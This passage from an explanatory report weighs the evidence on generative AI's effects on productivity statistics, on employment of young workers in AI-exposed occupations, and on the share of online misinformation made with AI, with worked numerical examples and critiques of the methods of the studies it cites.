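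They then ran the model as if it were 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. Output per hour was again the more optimistic measure, but neither was conclusive. Weak total factor productivity is therefore compatible with the early years of a boom. But this is only one precedent, and a slow period that never became a boom could have looked much the same.

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-support study and has a public bet on faster productivity growth, is the most confident that AI's effect already shows in national productivity figures. He estimates that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). In February 2026 he concluded that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", in which earlier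 spending on AI starts to raise measured output.

The occasion was a revision that cut the estimated US job gain for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant that fewer people had produced the year's output. But the difference of 403,000 jobs is only about a quarter of one percent of US employment, so it explains little of the jump in productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.7%. A single national total can't show whether the rest of the jump came from AI, the end of hoarding or something else. Brynjolfsson acknowledged that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm the trend. The 2.4% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 fits both a harvest phase and Syverson's steady 2.2% equally well.

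### Comparing industries

Economists can learn more by comparing industries than by looking at national figures, since a national event such as a change in interest rates affects many industries at once. If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have faster productivity growth than the others.

Syverson finds that sectors where a larger share of firms use AI tended to have a bigger increase in their contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI use. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance, though Syverson admits that leaving out a case that doesn't fit is statistically risky.

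Even a stronger correlation would be hard to interpret. About half of the 2019–2025 period came before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can't have caused the changes in those years. The causation may also run the other way. Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI, perhaps because they have more money and better managers.

The same problem affects comparisons by *AI exposure*, a score for how many of an industry's or occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) finds that productivity grows faster in highly exposed sectors such as information and finance than in sectors such as construction. But the trends in all these groups have been fairly consistent over time. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence of an AI effect than the gap itself.

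Other researchers disagree about whether there is a pattern at all. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds faster growth in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the national pickup. The pickup is also narrow. According to the Kansas City Fed, which published the study, industries that make up about 64% of the economy contributed nothing on balance, so the rest produced the whole net gain. This narrow gain could reflect the early spread of a new technology, or anything else that helped a few industries.

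Luck tried six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries' productivity sped up through 2024. Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but it did find a gain of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The main model in *Early Estimates* links AI to higher productivity, but the result becomes less robust when the researchers change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

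These results are less contradictory than they look. Researchers have few broad sectors to compare, and in late 2024 people were using generative AI in only about 4% of work hours. Any effect would be small enough that some researchers would find a weak positive relationship and others none, depending on their method. Luck reasonably concludes that the industry results rule out only effects large enough to change the productivity of whole industries by 2024.

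### The J-curve, and whether it can be wrong

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the *Solow paradox*. Fortune notes that the effect of computers did not appear in the productivity data until the late 1990s and early 2000s. Ma reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has adapted Solow's line to AI.

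One explanation for such delays is the *productivity J-curve*, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson described in 2021. To benefit from a new technology, companies usually have to retrain people and reorganise their work. This effort produces something of lasting value, but standard accounts record only its cost.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the second year, five of them stop making products and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the redesign lets the firm make 106 units.

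| Year | Products made | Value of redesign (unrecorded) | Recorded output per worker | True output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Recorded productivity falls by 5% in the second year, although everyone is still doing useful work. If the five had built a warehouse instead, the accounts would have counted it as output. In the third year recorded productivity rises by almost 12%, while the true increase is 6%. Total factor productivity is also misleading, because part of the six extra units is a return on the previous year's investment. Since nobody recorded that investment, the whole increase looks like a gain in efficiency.

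A critic can object that this theory fits any result, since flat productivity would mean AI is still in the dip and rising productivity would mean the gains have begun. Syverson does write that persistently slow growth alongside wide use of AI would not show that AI has no effect. Syverson also writes that productivity could be understated for well over a decade with earlier technologies, so by this reasoning no national figure published so far could count against AI.

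The objection is valid against anyone who treats the J-curve as evidence that AI is raising productivity, because the theory explains how a gain could be hidden but doesn't show that there is one. However, the theory makes predictions that researchers can check. In the example, recorded productivity falls only in the year when the five workers move. If they kept redesigning, recorded output would stay lower but would stop falling. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, the firm would have to move another 1% of its workers to unrecorded projects each year. After four years, 4% of the workforce would be doing this, and researchers could find them by asking people how they spend their time.

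The typical company shows little sign of effort on that scale. The median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues spent $2,000 on AI in 2025, while median revenue was $46 million. Even if reorganisation had cost ten times as much in staff time, that would be less than 0.1% of revenue. A few very large spenders raised the average to $5.8 million, and a deep dip in measured productivity is more likely at companies like those. Most of the others had barely started to invest, so the J-curve can't be lowering their measured productivity by much.

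The theory also predicts that the companies and industries that reorganise most will first fall behind and later pull ahead. If industries pulled ahead without first falling behind, that would suggest another cause. The theory also complicates Brynjolfsson's reading, because official figures overstate productivity growth in a harvest phase, so the 2.7% would be too high. Syverson, who helped develop the theory, thinks it is too early to say where on the curve the economy is.

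### What executives report

Executives can describe their own firms long before statisticians publish industry data. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported that it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. On average, they reported a productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year.

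The executives chose from five answers: no effect, or a small or large effect in either direction. The researchers counted a small effect, meaning less than 5%, as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average of 0.29% therefore depends on these assumed values and on the one executive in nine who reported any effect. "AI" also included robotics, self-driving vehicles and older machine learning, and only 41% of firms were using language models to generate text.

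These answers are good evidence against large effects at most firms but weaker evidence against small ones, because an executive whose sales rise or fall by 10% in a normal year is unlikely to notice a 1% gain from AI.

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at about the same time and found a larger effect. On average, the executives believed AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. They also estimated AI's effects on revenue and on the number of employees, and subtracting the employment effect from the revenue effect gives a gain in output per worker of only 0.6%.

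Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue takes time to catch up with real improvements. They note that the gain executives believed they had made in 2025 is about the same as the gain implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026. But both figures rest on the executives' own judgment, and they may instead have overestimated the benefit, as METR's programmers did. Even the 0.6% may overstate the national gain, because some of the extra revenue may have come from competitors.

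Executives in the United States reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, but 0.6% in a single year in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues. Differences in wording and in the choice of firms may explain the gap. Executives in both surveys expected larger gains in the following years, but their expectations are not evidence of an effect so far. The average gain in both surveys was well below 1% a year, roughly in line with the estimate from hours of use.

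### Late figures and revised figures

A contribution of half a percentage point a year or less is hard to detect because it is about as large as the corrections that statisticians make to their own figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau later revised this to 2.4%. It also raised the annualised rate for the quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%, mostly because newer data showed higher output.

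Revisions like these have changed people's minds. Imas originally wrote that the gains found in task studies were not yet visible in national statistics, then decided in March 2026, after a large upward revision, that signs of them had appeared. Changing one's view in response to better data is reasonable, but a later revision could lower the figures again, and neither revision would be evidence that AI was the cause.

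More detailed figures take even longer to come out. When Luck compared industries in 2026, the latest available were for 2024. They cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release and stop before programmers widely used AI agents, so they could not include an effect that began in 2025.

National statistics may miss some of AI's gains or record them in other industries. Statisticians estimate the output of many services from revenue, as Soto and colleagues explain, so falling prices can distort the estimate. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and halves its price. Unless the official price index captures the whole price cut, the firm will appear to have produced less than it did. The gain may also show up in another industry, for example when a manufacturer buys the cheaper contracts.

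The computer boom of the 1990s was hard to recognise for similar reasons. Economists were sure of it only once it was well under way, according to the San Francisco Fed, and the figures they had at the time were less clear than the later revisions.

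## Has generative AI cost young workers jobs?

When AI makes employees more productive, their employer can expand or hire fewer people. If it hires fewer, beginners suffer first, because they need a new job, while others can keep the one they have. Economists looking for AI's effect on employment have therefore paid most attention to people in their early twenties. Payroll records from a large group of American companies show that fewer of them work in occupations such as software development and customer support than did in late 2022. It is much less clear how much of that decline AI caused.

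### How the comparison works

Nobody can count the young bookkeepers whom companies would have employed in 2026 if ChatGPT had never appeared. Economists estimate the number by looking at occupations where AI can do less, using a method called *difference-in-differences*:

estimated effect = change in more exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

Suppose a town had 1,000 young bookkeepers and 1,000 young cleaners in November 2022, and has 950 bookkeepers and 1,050 cleaners in 2026. Bookkeeping jobs fell by 5% and cleaning jobs grew by 5%, so the estimated effect on bookkeeping is −10 percentage points. As in the customer-support study, the subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally.

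The estimate is right only if bookkeeping employment would also have grown by 5% without AI. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. The occupations can differ in other ways, such as size and pay, as long as employment in both would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether employment in the two occupations changed at the same rate before November 2022, but even if it did, something other than AI could have reduced bookkeeping employment in 2023.

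The method also assumes that AI had no effect on the comparison occupation. In the example, 50 people who would have become bookkeepers may have become cleaners instead. Total employment is still 2,000, but the estimate is −10 points because it counts those 50 people twice, as a loss in bookkeeping and as a gain in cleaning.

Researchers group occupations by AI exposure scores. Both sides of the main dispute rely on scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible work tasks are to language models. Bookkeepers, bank tellers and receptionists score fairly high, while cleaners and construction workers score low. High-scoring occupations are mostly office jobs and low-scoring ones are mostly manual, which means many events besides the arrival of AI could have affected the two groups differently.

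### The 19% gap

The best-known comparison is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore employed about 19% fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with the rest (89% of their 2022 number instead of 110%). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%, according to the economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

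Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment among people aged 35–49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample, so the records show no economy-wide displacement.

The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of young people's jobs that AI destroyed. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. Some of the young people in those occupations may otherwise have worked in more exposed ones, like the cleaners in the example who would have been bookkeepers. But employment grew in every older age group, so young people may also have fewer jobs in total than they would have had without AI.

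Several findings are consistent with AI reducing young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude, distinguishing requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people ask Claude to do tasks, by about 10% for each standard deviation of that measure, but it did not fall more where people ask for help more. Among workers over 40, employment had little or no association with requests to do tasks. One plausible reason is that language models are good at textbook knowledge, which beginners have, and worse at what people learn through years of practice. However, the link between textbook knowledge and weak employment growth for beginners is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for how many people in an occupation have degrees.

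Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupations is a useful check, because a slump in demand for bookkeeping should hurt bookkeepers of every age. The comparison is less useful if the cause is a slowdown in hiring, and in the ADP data the gap came from hiring. Employers hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but those who already had jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before.

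### What a hiring freeze does to an age group

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that a slowdown in hiring would produce this age pattern even without AI. They imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, it hires nobody and lays nobody off.

Suppose a profession has 100 workers of each age, so the 22–25 group has 400. Over the next year, no new 22-year-olds join. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the group, which shrinks to 300, a fall of 25%. The 26–30 group loses 100 people to the next group but gains the 100 who turned 26, so its size does not change, and the same is true of every older group. The profession has lost only the 100 people who reached the end of their careers, about 2% of its workforce, but the whole loss appears in the youngest group.

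The example shows that we can't identify the cause of a hiring slowdown just from seeing employment fall among young workers and stay stable among older ones. High interest rates would produce that pattern, and so would managers who think AI can do a beginner's work. A hiring slowdown can explain the gap between occupations only if hiring also slowed more in the occupations exposed to AI.

The table below extends the example by a few years to help judge how much the widening gap means. It compares the one-year freeze, after which hiring returns to 100 people a year, with a permanent cut in hiring from 100 to 80 people a year.

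| Years since the change | Workers aged 22–25 after a one-year freeze | Workers aged 22–25 if hiring stays 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 300 | 380 |
| 2 | 300 | 360 |
| 3 | 300 | 340 |
| 4 | 300 | 320 |
| 5 | 400 | 320 |

After a one-year hiring freeze, the group shrinks at once, stays small for three more years and then recovers. This does not resemble the ADP data, in which the gap grew steadily. A permanent cut in hiring fits better, because the group keeps shrinking for four years as smaller intakes replace larger ones. The growth of the gap from 15% to 19% therefore suggests only that hiring of young people in exposed occupations was still relatively low in 2026. It does not show that the cause was getting stronger. Companies also hire people aged 24 or 25, but the same logic applies.

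Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations depend more on new hires in their early twenties, because more of these jobs require a degree and people enter them later. But they find similar gaps among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new hires. The ageing effect is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

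### Timing and interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet think rising interest rates are the real cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Postings for junior and senior roles then fell roughly in parallel, whereas one would expect junior postings to fall faster if AI mainly replaced beginners.

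Skeptics also doubt that companies could have reacted to AI so fast. In the original version of the Stanford study, almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Even at the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI in the next six months to produce goods or services.

This objection is strong for 2022 and 2023, and the Stanford economists have partly conceded it. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers hiring across the whole firm. In this comparison, the decline among young workers becomes significant only in 2024, and the economists conclude that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A 2024 start fits the spread of AI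 in companies much better, but these within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices since the economists improved their data in 2026.

Whether interest rates can explain the rest depends on which workers they affect most. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional and technical services, which they describe as among the sectors most sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. In the least exposed fifth, the share is less than 2%. They add that job postings for exposed occupations also fell more sharply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. But in the ADP data, young workers' employment during those months held up better in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, so a steep fall in postings does not always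 mean a relative loss of jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply with estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation has historically responded to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates than average, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect how interest rates affect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office workers.

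The Stanford economists also note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. As the hiring example shows, even a one-off cut in hiring would cause some widening. The argument still has some force, because if high interest rates had caused the cut, hiring in exposed occupations should have started to catch up as rates came down. The gap is also about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms, so it is not simply a result of technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping.

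Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, provides an independent check using US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers, comparing industries within states instead of occupations. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Tucker finds that exposed industries are not especially sensitive to interest rates and estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

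Tucker's result makes interest rates a poor explanation for three quarters of the decline, but it does not show that AI caused that share. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have put the technology to use. Some managers may have paused hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or something else that happened at about the same time may have caused the drop.

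### Trends that began before ChatGPT

The parallel-trends assumption looks weak in the years before November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, back to 2018. This relative employment rose about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020, when office staff could work from home and many manual workers could not. It had fallen back to its earlier level by November 2022, and it fell about another 17 points by mid-2026.

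The economists argue that the end of a pandemic boom would explain the return to the old level but not a further fall of 17 points. That inference is reasonable, but the pace of the decline gives less support to AI as the cause. The decline averaged just over five points a year in the roughly two and a half years before ChatGPT's release (13 points in total) and just under five in the three and a half years afterwards (17 points), so the average rate shows no turning point at the release. For AI to be responsible for the later fall, its effect must have begun at about the time the effect of an earlier cause ended. This could have happened, but the data fit a single long-running cause, such as the spread of remote work, about equally well.

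Education is another possible confounder. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6, a difference that could be due to chance.

Which figure is closer to AI's effect depends on why recent graduates are struggling. If the pandemic disrupted their education and left them less prepared for work, education is a confounder and the smaller figure is closer. But if they are struggling because AI can do what universities taught them, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these possibilities, because there are few lightly exposed graduate jobs to compare with the heavily exposed ones. No occupation in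 the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), avoids this problem by studying only graduates and comparing them by subject. It finds that employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points among those with the most exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Having a degree cannot explain this difference, since everyone in the study has one, but demand for particular subjects could still have changed for reasons other than AI.

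### Do companies that use AI hire fewer beginners?

Exposure scores measure where AI could be useful, not whether anyone uses it. If AI use caused the decline, we would expect companies that use it to hire fewer beginners than similar companies that don't. In Denmark, they did not hire fewer, at least until the end of 2024.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and accounting. They linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay. Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several of these occupations. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not lose more of these jobs than other workplaces, even if they also provided training and their own chatbot.

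The estimates are precise enough to put a limit on AI's role. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the data rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of staff who are early in their careers. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so the largest possible effect on the national share is:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The actual share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. By this calculation, companies' adoption of chatbots could explain at most a quarter of the Danish decline.

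Total hours at these workplaces and the earnings of individual chatbot users also changed by no more than 2%. This may be because employers got more or different work from the same staff; 85% of the users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job.

France shows a similar contrast. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) find in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Danish study because total employment may be too broad a measure to detect a change among beginners.

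Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also be misleading. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are more likely to use AI. Those firms' growth could hide a loss of junior jobs. The comparison also misses jobs lost because of AI at firms that don't use it, though these would belong in AI's net effect. A firm might stop hiring junior staff because its managers expect AI to do junior employees' work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible reason for the decline.

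The Danish data also end in December 2024. If AI began to affect hiring only that year, as the Stanford within-firm estimates suggest, the study covers only the start of that effect. It is strong evidence that companies' use of chatbots did not cause most of the decline before 2025, but it can't rule out a larger effect from the AI agents that spread afterwards.

### Different measures and real conflicts

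Some studies that people cite against the Stanford result measure something else. Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, track the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce. They reason in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations at greatest risk should employ fewer people. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

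This agrees with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues find for workers of all ages. Workers aged 22–25 are too few to change the total much. They make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 21-point shortfall among that 57% is about 12% of the age group, or at most 1.2% of all employees. Even if AI had caused the whole gap and none of those affected had found other work, a loss of that size spread over three and a half years would be easy to miss in national figures.

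Unemployment statistics are also an imperfect test. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen by similar amounts among young graduates and young people without a degree, although graduates work in occupations much more exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) extends the comparison to August 2026 and finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young non-graduates.

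Unemployment can stay the same while exposed occupations lose young workers, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is still employed. Others may not be looking for work. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, find that the decline in those occupations came mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce. Official unemployment figures leave out people who aren't looking, but Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted a job without looking for one, and still found no significant increase. Their result makes it less likely that AI has left large numbers of graduates without work, but it is little help in estimating how many have settled for a different job.

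Findings on pay also appear to conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed jobs, while *Graduating into Disruption* finds a 13% fall in earnings. Both can be right if each job pays about what it used to but fewer graduates get the better-paid ones.

ADP's records and the government's American Community Survey both measure young workers' employment by occupation, but their results conflict. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample and by 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's confidence interval ran from a 5.5-point deficit to a 1.1-point lead for the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this comparison themselves and warn against applying the size of their ADP result to the whole economy.

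The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where ADP's records show a gap of 7 points, but exposed occupations in the survey did 25 points better than less exposed ones. Part of the discrepancy may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, and part from ADP's sample, which contains few small firms. If young people found similar jobs at small or new companies, ADP's records would show a loss that did not occur in the country as a whole.

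The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs young Americans have lost to AI. There is good evidence from payroll, survey and Census records that employers in office-based industries have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. AI probably contributed from 2024 onwards, given that the losses are concentrated in work that people hand over to it. But the decline began earlier, the estimate halves when the economists control for education, and Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots lost no more beginners than the others. All of this evidence is consistent with an effect of a few percentage points in exposed jobs, but not with AI having caused the entire gap.

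## How much misinformation is made with AI, and what difference does it make?

Unlike the economists who disagree about young workers, researchers who study misinformation don't agree on what to count. Their estimates of the share of misinformation that involves AI range from about 2% to about 25%. Much of this range comes from differences in the denominator, which can be the claims that fact-checkers investigated, the posts that users flagged, or the posts that people saw. Readers can't learn much from a figure for *prevalence*, the share of a defined whole that has some feature at a given time, unless they know what the whole is.

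Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whether or not the person who posted it meant to deceive. "Disinformation" usually implies an intent to deceive, which researchers can rarely determine from a post.

### What fact-checkers count

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, surveys its member fact-checkers every month. In June 2026, 210 of the 1,361 articles they published in the EU and Norway, or 15%, dealt with AI-made content, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). EDMO attributes the rise from about 11% in May to a craze for AI-made videos of football supporters. The share had been 14% in November 2025 (EDMO, 2025) and a record 16% that December (EDMO, 2026), so it was no higher in mid-2026 than six months earlier.

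Other counts are higher. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity's staff check. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which compiles fact-checks from around the world, found AI in 94 of 379 claims (25%) in May 2026, more than twice EDMO's share for that month. ImageWhisperer's figures also imply a share of about 34% in the previous period, but the world's misinformation is unlikely to have changed that much in a month.

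A selection effect explains much of this. Fact-checkers can investigate only a small fraction of the claims that circulate, and they choose ones that are spreading fast and that they can disprove. A fabricated video of a politician meets both conditions better than a vague insinuation does. If a newsroom hires a specialist in fake images, the share of its fact-checks that involve AI will rise even if nothing has changed online.

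A count of AI-made falsehoods is even harder to interpret without the total number of fact-checks. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a study by the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa found 160 fact-checks of AI-made falsehoods in 2023, 578 in 2025 and 205 in the first three months of 2026. Part of the increase could come from fact-checkers publishing more or paying more attention to AI, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. Full Fact had predicted that AI would be a relatively small part of the picture in 2025, but wrote in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* that it then saw "a step change in volume".

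### Flagged posts and the trouble with detectors

Users of the social network X can attach a correction to a misleading post, and X displays it if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 91,452 posts with such corrections from January 2023 to January 2025, about 5% of which contained AI-generated material. That share is much lower than the one fact-checkers found, perhaps partly because the study period ended before the growth they saw in 2025.

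To sort the posts, Drolsbach and Pröllochs had a language model read each correction and decide whether it referred to AI-generated content. Three research assistants then checked 400 posts. They saw AI in 75% of the posts that the model had classed as AI-made, and in 22% of those it had not. If the assistants were right and the model wrong, the true share would be:

0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.22 ≈ 25%

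That is five times the published figure. The assistants often disagreed with one another and may have suspected AI too readily, so theirs isn't a better estimate. But the gap shows how unstable any such figure is. When AI-made posts are a small minority, mislabeling even a modest share of the others can add more posts to the count than the AI-made ones do.

AI-written text is harder to identify than AI-made pictures, which can have visible flaws such as misshapen hands. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) ran two detection programs on MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. The programs classed 0.93% of posts from 2021 as machine-written, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from the first months of 2024, when the data end. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so many of the posts flagged from that year must be false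 alarms or the output of older tools such as translation software.

Macko and colleagues argue that at least 93% of the flagged posts are machine-written, because the detectors did at least that well on test collections. This doesn't follow, because about half or more of the texts in those collections were machine-written, compared with only a few in a hundred in MultiClaim. On the test collection of social media posts, the detectors caught 50% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the human-written ones. If 200 of 10,000 real posts are machine-written, the detectors will flag 100 of them and just over 100 of the 9,800 that people wrote, so more than half the flags will be wrong.

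The two kinds of error can be corrected for together:

share flagged = p × share caught + (1 − p) × share wrongly flagged

With the error rates above, the true share of machine-written posts, p, comes out at about zero for 2021, 1.6% for 2023 and 2.2% for early 2024. The errors roughly cancel, and the share still rises after ChatGPT's release. With the error rates from another test collection, of student essays and news articles, every flagged post in MultiClaim could be a false alarm. The increase is therefore better established than the level, and both describe a period when the technology was much weaker. People also use chatbots to translate and polish their own writing, so a machine-written post may contain a lie that a person invented.

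### What people see

The harm from misinformation is best judged as a share of what people see, because a post that nobody reads does no harm. SIMODS, a project led by the non-profit Science Feedback, has come closest to measuring this. It covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports on October 2025.

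The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Only LinkedIn gave them the random sample they had asked for, so they searched the other platforms with about 100 keywords per language. They then drew an *exposure-weighted sample* of 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views so that a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers classified each post. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of the posts and agreed with the first 85% of the time.

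Prevalence is the number of misleading posts (M) divided by the total of misleading, credible (C) and unverifiable (U) posts, the last being mostly opinion. For each misleading post, the fact-checkers also noted whether it contained AI-generated images or video. If A is the number that did, the two shares can be multiplied:

M/(M + C + U) × A/M = A/(M + C + U)

The two shares can be multiplied because both come from the same sample, which is weighted by views. If the second were a share of all misleading posts regardless of views, the product would have no clear meaning.

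| Platform | Misleading posts | Of those, with AI images or video | Misleading posts with AI, as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The lowest figures are based on very few posts. With about 2,000 posts per platform, the 0.5% for X probably represents fewer than ten. TikTok's figure is more reliable, with a confidence interval for misleading posts of 22.6% to 27.5%.

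TikTok's 6% comes from a sample of posts on public affairs, which leaves out entertainment, sport and most of the other things people open the app for. If posts on public affairs were a tenth of a user's viewing (an invented figure), AI-made misinformation would be 0.6% of it, plus any among the rest. The keywords also skewed the sample towards misleading posts, because only half were neutral words such as "migrants". The other half were phrases that often or mostly appear in misleading posts, such as "climate scam". The denominator also leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without stating a falsehood. Including them would lower the 6% to about 4.5%.

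Other choices lower the figures. The fact-checkers looked for AI only in pictures and video, so a false article written by a chatbot counts as misleading but not as AI-made. They also judged by eye, so they would miss the most convincing fakes.

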